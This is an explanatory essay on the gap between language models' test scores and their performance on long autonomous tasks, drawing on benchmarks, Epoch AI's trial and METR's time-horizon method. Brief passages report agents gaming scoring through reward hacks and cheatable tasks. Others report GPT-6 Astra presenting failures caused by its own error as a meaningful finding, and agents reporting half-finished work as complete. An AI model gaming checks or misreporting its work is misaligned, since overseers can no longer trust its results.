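# The gap between language models' knowledge performance and long-horizon autonomous task performance

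## What would it mean for intelligence and agency to come apart in a language model?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Models such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude have scored as well as human experts on written tests of knowledge and reasoning, but have done much worse at long tasks they must carry out alone. This difference may mean that the models have intelligence but lack agency, the capacity to pursue goals through their own action. It could also have simpler causes, such as small errors that add up over many steps.

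At the start of 2025, a language model could answer a graduate-level science question in seconds, but nobody could safely leave it alone for an afternoon with an assistant's inbox and calendar. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that the best models beat experts on most exam-style problems at a fraction of the cost, but could not reliably do the job of a remote executive assistant. METR also tested models on software and reasoning tasks. The models succeeded almost every time on tasks that take a human expert less than four minutes, but less than one time in ten on tasks that take an expert more than about four hours.

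Those figures are now old. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview from January 2026, cites a "time horizon" of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, meaning that METR expects the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. The gap had not closed by July 2026, when *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed more than 1,500 papers on the problem. The survey describes models that solve problems that would have counted as research a few years earlier but, on tasks of several hours, lose track of an earlier decision or report half-finished work as complete.

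### From language model to AI agent

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the first stage of training. The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A separate program compares this output with the actual word and adjusts the strengths of the connections between the network's simulated neurons to make that word more probable. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had about 175 billion of these connection strengths. After training on enough text, the network writes fluently and can reproduce much of what people have written down. Later stages make it useful. For instance, human workers pick the better of several answers, and developers train the model towards their choices.

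The model still only takes in and produces text (or, in newer models, images and sound as well). It cannot open a file, and it does nothing until somebody sends it a prompt. To make it act, engineers surround it with software called a scaffold, or harness.

Suppose someone uses such a system to find an hour next week when five people are free, book a room and send the invitations. The scaffold passes the request to the model along with a list of tools. The model writes a line that requests the five calendars. The scaffold parses that line as a tool call, fetches the calendars and sends them back to the model with the text so far. The model then picks an hour and writes a request for a room. No room is free, so the scaffold adds that result to the text, and the model has to use it to try another hour. This loop of choosing an action, calling a tool and reading the result repeats until the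 model outputs a message that the task is done or the scaffold stops it. The model and its scaffold together make up an AI agent.

Scaffolds can do more than run the loop. Chen, Wang and Qu include storing notes that the model can write and read, retrying after a failure, and managing several models working together. The notes matter because a model can attend to only so much text at once and keeps nothing between calls except what the scaffold passes back to it. A scaffold that writes good summaries can therefore help a model with a small context window work through a task of many steps. Even a model with an enormous window may begin every session with no memory of the last.

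"AI agent" is an engineering term, and applying it to a system does not establish that the system has agency. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) treat agency as a status that emerges from social interaction and varies with the observer. They add that companies may gain from persuading the public that their models are agents, since blame can then pass from the developer to the software. A reader can accept this warning about the term without accepting their account of agency.

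### How a test differs from a long task

A knowledge test here means a set of self-contained questions, which may test reasoning as well as recall. The model answers each question in one response, and an examiner marks it against a key. A long-horizon task needs many steps that depend on one another. Adding questions to an exam doesn't make it a long-horizon task, since ten short mathematics problems do not add up to one long problem, as a METR researcher remarks in the essay *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*. A wrong answer to the third question doesn't affect the fourth. In the room-booking example, however, misreading a calendar at the start spoils every later step, and the error may not show until five people turn up at the wrong time.

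Tests also require few decisions beyond solving the problem, because someone else has chosen the question, stated it completely and decided what counts as a right answer. In a long task, the model has to decide what to do next, how much time to spend on it and when to give up on an approach. The METR researcher notes in the essay that an eight-hour programming job tends to require taste in design, and that a month-long one probably involves talking to the people who want the software. Long tasks therefore differ from tests in several ways at once, and a drop in performance does not show which difference caused it.

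A strong exam result is some guide to how a person will do at work, which is part of why the gap in models seems odd. Mitchell points out in The Yale Review that exams written for humans make assumptions about the candidate, such as that they haven't memorised large parts of the internet. When such an assumption fails, the score may no longer predict what it predicts for a person. Mitchell uses the phrase "jagged intelligence" for the wider pattern, in which a model does excellently on one problem and fails on another that looks much the same to a human. Failure on long tasks might be just another example of this pattern, in which case there would be no need to suppose that intelligence and agency have separated.

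### Definitions that leave the question open

A definition of intelligence can easily settle whether a model could be intelligent without agency. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, especially new ones, through flexible and appropriate behaviour. On that definition, a system that cannot finish an afternoon's work is to that extent less intelligent, and a system could hardly be intelligent but lack agency.

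Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, that current language models already have general intelligence, which they take to be the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Johnson's description of the commentary for the University of California, they cite gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They reply to the objection that the models lack agency by saying that "intelligence does not require autonomy", and compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answers accurately but only when asked. If an oracle can be fully intelligent, intelligence can exist without agency, and no experiment on long tasks is needed to show it.

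Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. He complains that the commentary gives almost no argument against this view. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that benchmarks measure particular abilities under controlled conditions, so success on them does not establish general intelligence. If that is right, a model that scores well on tests but lacks agency is not necessarily an example of intelligence without agency.

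Definitions of intelligence and agency should leave open whether a language model can have much of one and little of the other. Intelligence can mean the capacity to solve problems, including unfamiliar ones, across many subjects. This definition covers both problems that are given ready-made and problems that arise in the middle of a job, without assuming that the same capacity handles both. Agency can mean the capacity to pursue goals through one's own action. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) treats it as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. On this account, even a robotic vacuum cleaner has a little agency. Long tasks put the most strain on planning and self-monitoring,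 so a model might be weak in those and strong in the other capacities, and there would be no yes-or-no answer to whether it has agency.

Chai and Railton expect intelligence and agency to grow together. On their account, flexible problem-solving evolved from a cycle in which an animal acts, finds that the outcome differs from what it expected, and corrects itself. They also cite AlphaZero, which reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. But their argument is most convincing for a learner that has to act to gain knowledge. A language model gets most of its knowledge from text written by people who had already acted, so it might be an exception.

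### Floridi's opposite claim

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues the reverse, that language models have agency without intelligence. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he says they work on the form of texts and understand nothing of their content. He cites ChatGPT's foolish answer in January 2023 when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Yet the systems act successfully and can learn to do better, which Floridi links to reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into a better conversational partner. A sea wave also affects the world, he says, but it cannot learn to affect it differently. He concludes that "we have liberated agency from intelligence." He has kept to this thesis since. A Moritz College of Law notice for the lecture *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* describes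 AI as systems that solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning.

*Transforming Agency* (2024) reverses Floridi's formula, calling the same systems "(collective) intelligence without agency". The intelligence is collective because the models learn from a mass of human writing. They lack agency because, on this account, an agent has to sustain itself and act by its own norms, as a bacterium does when it swims towards sugar. The two positions disagree much less about what the systems do than the opposing formulas suggest. Floridi defines agency loosely, as effective action that improves with feedback, but his definition of intelligence is demanding and includes understanding. *Transforming Agency* has a strict definition of agency and a looser one of intelligence. Floridi counts solving a problem as successful action, while Chen, Belkin and colleagues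 count it as intelligence. Gilestro objects that Floridi's conclusion follows from the definitions and that no evidence could overturn it. The same objection applies to the reversed formula, at least when someone uses it to explain why an agent failed to book a room.

### Four readings of the gap

An explanation of the gap has to say what would happen if something changed. Four are worth separating.

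In its strong form, the dissociation reading is that models already have the intelligence that long work requires but lack a separate capacity for agency, which neither more knowledge nor better engineering of the present kind will supply. No one seems to have defended this view in print, and it is best treated as a hypothesis. *Transforming Agency* uses similar wording but explicitly leaves open whether a system could complete many-step tasks efficiently without genuine agency. Chen, Belkin and colleagues say only that intelligence does not need autonomy. The nearest thing to an empirical version comes from Ege Erdil, a former researcher at the institute Epoch AI. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* lists slow progress on "agency" among Erdil's reasons for expecting AI to transform the economy only after several decades. The episode itself, Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*,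 also discusses the supply of data for agentic tasks, an obstacle that more data could remove.

On the reliability reading, agents lack only accuracy. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, will finish a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this hypothesis in response to METR's results, and *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* accepts it as part of the explanation but doubts its simplest versions. METR observed in 2025 that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with knowing how to do single steps. That observation fits the reliability reading and a missing capacity for agency equally well.

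Chen, Wang and Qu state the scaffolding reading most clearly. They report that the software around a model often limits the length of task an agent can complete more than the model itself does. They describe working out how much each contributes as one of the field's main open problems.

On the training-emphasis reading, the gap reflects what developers have rewarded. The METR researcher thinks models have probably trained on many short tasks and few long ones, because short tasks are easier to make and a fixed budget of computing power covers more of them. Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are hard for machines, is the subject of a similar dispute. As an example of the paradox, Erdil (2024) writes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph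 until the 2010s. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it reflects what researchers have found worth working on. If that is right, weak performance at long tasks may be due more to past priorities than to any special difficulty in agency.

| Reading | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Dissociation | The length of task that agents can finish stays short while scores on knowledge tests climb. Failures persist after single steps become more accurate and scaffolds improve. |
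| Reliability | The failure rate on long tasks follows from the error rate on single steps. |
| Scaffolding | The same model does much better or much worse when engineers change the software around it. |
| Training emphasis | The gap closes for the kinds of work on which developers train models, and stays open for other kinds. |

Evidence already counts against the first prediction of the strong dissociation reading. By March 2025, METR had found that the length of tasks models could finish had doubled about every seven months for six years. A weaker claim is that intelligence and agency are separate capacities that both improve, each at its own pace. This claim is harder to test, and rising task lengths alone do not refute it.

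The other three readings can all be true at once. The METR researcher distinguishes the history that made models weak at long tasks from the property that makes them fail at one. The training reading is about the history. That history could have caused the frequent step errors, and a good scaffold could hide some of them. Even a real lack of agency could have arisen because developers seldom trained for it. The training reading and the strong dissociation reading conflict only over the remedy. If practice on long tasks teaches models to finish them, the strong reading is false, even if the models of 2024 did lack something more than accuracy.

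## How wide is the gap between test scores and long autonomous work?

Comparing exam scores with agent scores can mislead when the scores come from different models. It is better to compare a single model's results on both, at a known date.

### One model at a time, 2023 to 2026

In two benchmarks from November 2023, GPT-4 came much closer to human scores on hard science questions than on multi-step tasks that need little expertise. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard even with a search engine. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right and GPT-4 got 39%. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has questions that take several steps of browsing, reading files and combining information. People answered 92% correctly, and GPT-4 with plug-in tools answered 15%. GPT-4 was still well below people on both,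 and its GPQA score was only 14 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

A year later, models had nearly caught up on the exam. In October 2024, Anthropic announced an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet that scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the hardest and best-checked questions. On OSWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates a computer by looking at screenshots, the same model completed 14.9% of tasks, while people completed about 72%. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) tested it in a simulated software firm with a code repository and colleagues to message, where it completed 24% of its tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30% in 2025.

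The gap looked widest at the end of 2025. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions at the edge of academic knowledge on which leading models had scored below 10% in January 2025. The same model scored 1.25% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made of real freelance projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

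In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to Latent Space. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a later version of the computer-use benchmark, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index.

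| Date | Model | Knowledge test | Work as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | GPT-4 | GPQA: 39% | GAIA: 15% |
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPQA Diamond: 65% | OSWorld: 14.9%; TheAgentCompany: 24% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPQA Diamond: 91.9%; Humanity's Last Exam: 37.5% | Remote Labor Index: 1.25% |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | FrontierMath, hardest version: 97.6% | OSWorld 2.0: 72.6%; Remote Labor Index: about 21% |

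Scores in the last column fell between 2024 and 2025 because researchers gave agents harder work, so they don't show a trend in agents' ability. Some of the tasks are also short. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classes GAIA among the shorter-horizon benchmarks, and many agent benchmarks involve fewer than 30 tool calls per attempt. Subtracting one column from the other would therefore give a meaningless number. But in each row the model did far better at answering questions than at the hardest practical work anyone had given it. By 2026, the shorter kinds of practical work largely no longer showed this gap.

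In autumn 2025, models' scores already depended heavily on the kind of work tested. OpenAI had just published GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that performance on it more than doubled from GPT-4o (spring 2024) to GPT-5 (summer 2025). According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, judges usually preferred the output of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to human professionals' work in software development, although no model beat people in every job. One GDPval task is to write a formal report to a police chief on buying new duty rifles. This is real work, but the brief is complete and the product is a single document. Weeks later, GPT-5 scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

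### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. The Decoder reports 240 projects worth $144,000, or about $600 each on average, from 358 verified freelancers. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with the paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

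In October 2025 the best agent automated six of 240 projects, a rate of 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5). In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On the full set, 41.3% would be about 99 projects.

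The best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. Some of the increase came from scaffolds, which were stronger in the July results than in the earlier ones. Even so, the 2.5% figure is badly out of date, though people still quote it as proof that agents cannot do real work.

Human performance on the Remote Labor Index is less clear than on GPQA, where experts took the same test as the models and scored 65%. The Remote Labor Index compares an agent's work with one professional's finished delivery, and a second competent freelancer given the same brief would presumably fall short of it some of the time. A human-level agent might therefore score well below 100%. The 41.3% score still means that evaluators preferred the human's work on nearly three in five projects, but the gap to human performance is smaller than the gap to 100%.

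An improvement that hardly shows in short exchanges can evidently matter a great deal on a whole project. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both at 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale combining results from many benchmarks. The two models also nearly tie on freelance work, where Fable 5.2 then did about twice as many projects as either. From everyday use, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the model is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but he recommends it for tasks that are difficult, very complex or long.

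### UltraHorizon and the cost of a longer task

Freelance projects differ from exam questions in more than length. UltraHorizon tries to isolate the effect of length. Luo and colleagues built three artificial worlds with hidden rules and asked agents to work them out by experiment. Outside knowledge does not help, so models lose the advantage they have on most tests.

The simplest world, Mystery Grid, is a ten-by-ten board scattered with the letters A to E. The agent starts with 20 units of energy and loses one with each move. Landing on a letter changes its score or energy according to a rule it has to discover. Letter A, for instance, adds two points if the number of steps so far is divisible by three, and otherwise subtracts one. The agent can restart on a fresh board, run Python code and keep notes. In a second world, the agent submits pairs of five-letter sequences and has to infer the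 five operations that transform them. The third is a genetics laboratory for an alien organism with three copies of each gene, where the agent crosses specimens to learn how they inherit traits. At the end, the agent writes down the rules, and another model, DeepSeek-R1, grades the answer.

A standard run took more than 60 tool calls and 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the heaviest runs averaged more than 400 calls and 200,000 tokens. Luo and colleagues tested five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Gemini did best in two of the three worlds, and all five did poorly on the letter sequences. Human participants outscored the models, even though such models often beat human baselines on mathematical reasoning.

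More time did not reliably help. Letting the agents decide when to stop raised Gemini's scores by about four points in two of the worlds, but it lowered Qwen3-235b's by more than six on the letter sequences, apparently because the model gave up or settled on an answer too early. The same freedom cut DeepSeek-V3's tool calls in the genetics laboratory from about 71 to about 12. When the step limit was varied, GLM-4.5 did best on Mystery Grid with 125 steps and slightly worse with 150, and it did best in the laboratory with 25, the smallest limit.

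To separate length from difficulty, Luo and colleagues varied the number of letters on the grid from one to five and let GLM-4.5 explore without limit. Its score fell at every stage:

| Hidden rules | Score (% of available points) | Average tool calls | Rules found per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4 | 46 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 70 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 9.37 | 84 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 7.03 | 87 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 5.62 | 88 | 0.28 |

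The paper concludes that the length of the task could be the main obstacle, more than the difficulty of inferring any one rule. The last column, which follows from the paper's scoring method, suggests a different explanation. The score is a percentage of the points available, and each extra rule adds to that total. GLM-4.5 found the same number of rules per run, a little over a quarter of one, whether there were two rules or five, so most of the fall in its percentage comes from the increase in available points.

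The experiment still shows a problem with longer tasks. If GLM-4.5 had found each of the five rules as often as it found a single one, it would have discovered about 1.7 of them. It had unlimited attempts, but it made less than twice as many tool calls for five rules as for one, so its effort per rule fell from 46 calls to about 18. It may have stopped too soon or lost track of what it had already learned. But length cannot be the main reason it also failed about two times in three when there was only one rule to find. The experiment supports the modest claim that a 2025 model did not increase its effort in proportion to the size of the task.

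Newer models have not been given the same test, but they do much better at other long games. Mantell and Stewart describe a benchmark based on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which the player builds a deck of cards and makes a long series of choices that depend on earlier ones. In six months the best models went from rarely winning to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest difficulty, Astra won 17% and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The game is nearly ten years old and the models' training data included a lot about it, so the researchers also tested models on its 2026 sequel. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest difficulty, compared with about 95% for top players.

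The evidence is less encouraging on whether models improve with practice than on whether they can keep up a long run of good moves. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) describes a benchmark in which models played the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from experience.

### Epoch AI's trial of its own work

Benchmarks usually contain tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train for them. Epoch AI tried to avoid both problems by testing models on the work its staff do. In a small first attempt in February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to get the best agents of the day to do Ho's own job, and they failed every task.

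By October the trial had grown to six models and eleven tasks, including graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools and the planning of experiments. Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting an average of 65% of the marking criteria. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over, but the work fell short on every task of what Epoch would accept from an employee without changes.

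In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Each step was technically competent, but it presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do, when its own mistake had caused them. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart too crowded for a reader to learn anything from it. The models were better at coding and data analysis, where the task was well defined.

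Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee. This is some of the most direct evidence of the gap, because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the top two scores on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines results from multiple benchmarks.

Eleven tasks at one research institute are a small sample, however, and the standard is demanding. New employees also hand in work that needs revision, but they get comments and a second try. As models improved, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that job.

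At 65%, a model can be useful but still fail as a replacement, because someone has to find the missing third, and that may take as long as doing the work. Fortune (2026) reports a similar pattern from an MIT study. In late 2025, models produced minimally sufficient work on roughly 65% of tasks, but their chance of producing superior work never passed 50%, however much time they had. A reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article cites the early Remote Labor Index, where 45.6% of failures were work below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. In these results, agents finish a job badly at least as often as they break down partway.

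### Long projects that models have carried through

Several projects from 2026 are far longer than anything in Epoch's trial. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and Claude ported it in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

The port was not strictly autonomous, because an engineer oversaw it. But the supervision must have been light relative to the amount of code. The port averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day, so an engineer reading for ten hours a day would have had to check about 80 lines a minute to see them all. People must have contributed mostly by setting up the work, steering it and judging the results. Claude also did not have to decide what to build, because a port comes with an unusually complete specification. The old program shows what the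 new one should do, and automatic tests can compare the two.

Anthropic lists other long projects from its testing of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. The models helped the company's engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. They also designed three working electronic devices and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. For the proof too, the mathematics already existed and software can confirm every step. The list also includes solutions to two open problems in black hole physics, so not all the successes are translations of finished work.

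Success at large software projects is not enough to establish how good a model is at software in general. Latent Space's early testers ran more than 20 billion tokens through GPT-6 Astra and judged it a fully capable AI engineer. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to law. The model came first overall but did badly at software engineering. These opposite results came from different tasks, and the change in model version may also have contributed.

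### The gap at the end of 2026

Language models can now do long tasks as well as pass exams. With light supervision, they can complete a very large software project, and on their own they can operate a computer for most of an hour or win a long strategy game at ordinary difficulty. The best model matches a paid freelancer on about two in five projects.

Language models still fail most of the freelance projects, and none has met Epoch's standard for an employee. They fall short of that standard in designing informative experiments, noticing when a surprising result is their own error, and knowing what a reader needs from a chart. They also play the hardest strategy games well below the level of top players and, as of July, had shown little ability to learn from repeated attempts.

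Models did better at porting half a million lines of code than at designing one graphic, even though the port was a much bigger job. The port had a clear target and a quick way to check progress, whereas the graphic depended on taste. An explanation of the gap has to account for that difference as well as for the effect of adding more steps.

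## How is the length of task a model can finish measured?

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, which puts ten-second and ten-hour jobs on the same scale. It then estimates the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, called the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which METR predicts an 80% success rate.

### From tasks to a curve

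Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single actions that take a programmer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software problems that take people from one minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute one is to write a script that converts data between two formats, inferring the conversion rules from example files. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. A program marks every task.

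METR then pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.) Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

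Next, the AI agent tries the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with the organisation's current estimates, describes the procedure. Staff choose a scaffold, adjust it on a small set of practice tasks, then launch six independent runs on each test task, with a limit on time and tokens. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at human level, which for the RE-Bench problems is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for reward hacks, in which an agent passes by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and correct those scores.

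METR now has a set of successes and failures at different task lengths. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0 and 1, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. The formula is:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. METR knows t and fits h and β to the agent's results. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, and σ(0) is one half. Because of the logarithms, only ratios of times matter, so going from 10 minutes to 20 lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from 10 hours to 20.

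Suppose an agent has a horizon of 120 minutes and a β of 0.6. A 480-minute task is four times as long as the horizon, or two doublings. The expression in brackets is therefore 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, and σ(−1.2) is about 0.23, so the agent should succeed about 23% of the time. We can find the 80% horizon by reversing the calculation. σ(x) is 0.8 when x is about 1.39, and 1.39 divided by 0.6 is about 2.31 doublings. Halving 120 minutes 2.31 times gives about 24 minutes.

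| Human time for the task | Predicted success (h = 120 minutes, β = 0.6) |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

These numbers are close to those for GPT-5. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, METR gave the model a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes when it came out. Those figures imply a β of about 0.56. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

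The headline horizon leaves out β, which can matter a lot to someone deciding what to delegate. If the agent in the example had a β of 1.2, its 50% horizon would still be two hours, but its 80% horizon would be 54 minutes instead of 24. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same formula to mathematical problems and notes that this flexibility requires estimating one more number for each model than if success decayed exponentially with task length.

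Many jobs need a success rate above 80%. The example agent's 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds, but METR doesn't report 99% horizons for any agent. Measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can run by itself. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. Agents often write a program in one go, where a person would build it up by trial and error. GPT-6 Astra's 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0 was running time, so it can't be compared with a time horizon.

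Completing many short tasks also does not give a model a long time horizon. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one at the same time. It would likewise count searching ten million words for one fact as a short task done many times, because many people could each search part of the text.

An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon, so it doesn't necessarily have an even chance on each one. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If every run had been an independent coin toss, six runs on the same task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time, so success depended much more on the task than on luck. Nguyen and Fithian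 (2026) found that this pattern is general in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. An agent's runs on a task all agreed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that a METR-style curve predicts for independent runs.

The simplest version of the reliability reading is that models fail because of occasional random slips. Such slips would cause some runs of a task to fail but not others. They can't easily explain why GPT-5 failed every run of a third of the tasks near its horizon, unless slips were far more likely on those tasks than on others of the same length.

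The two hours are also the time a task takes a skilled person who is new to the project. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At that ratio, a two-hour task could take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A company that measures tasks by its own staff's times would therefore expect too much of an agent with a two-hour horizon.

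Perhaps most important for explaining the gap, a horizon measures difficulty in units of time. The eight-hour tasks differ from the nine-minute ones in more than the number of steps. One of them involves making a trading-simulation tool run 30 times faster, which takes specialised knowledge of graphics processors as well as persistence. Kwa and colleagues say that the tasks under a minute measure knowledge relevant to software engineering, so part of the scale is close to a knowledge test. When an agent passes the short tasks and fails the long ones, its horizon doesn't show whether it failed because there were more steps or because the steps were harder.

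### Where the task suite runs out

In early 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its suite, with 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, scoring errors and tasks that were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR has measured how long humans take on only five of them and uses estimates for the other 26. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks in the whole suite lack valid measured times.

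Timing people on long tasks takes many hours of professional work. If four people each spend eight hours on a task, that adds up to 32 hours. METR still has to estimate the task's length if too few of them succeed.

This was less of a problem when agents had horizons of a few minutes. In version 1.1, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned against taking the 12 hours literally, since the suite was nearly saturated. A strong agent passes most of the tasks, so its curve crosses 50% at a length where the suite has few tasks, and one or two results can move the crossing by hours.

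Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. Its November update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

### Are the tasks too tidy and too few?

METR's tasks are poor evidence of how AI will affect jobs. Each task is self-contained, has a stated definition of success, and is scored by a program, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score. Even so, people often share METR's graph of horizons as a sign of what will happen to jobs. The usual implication, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, is that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

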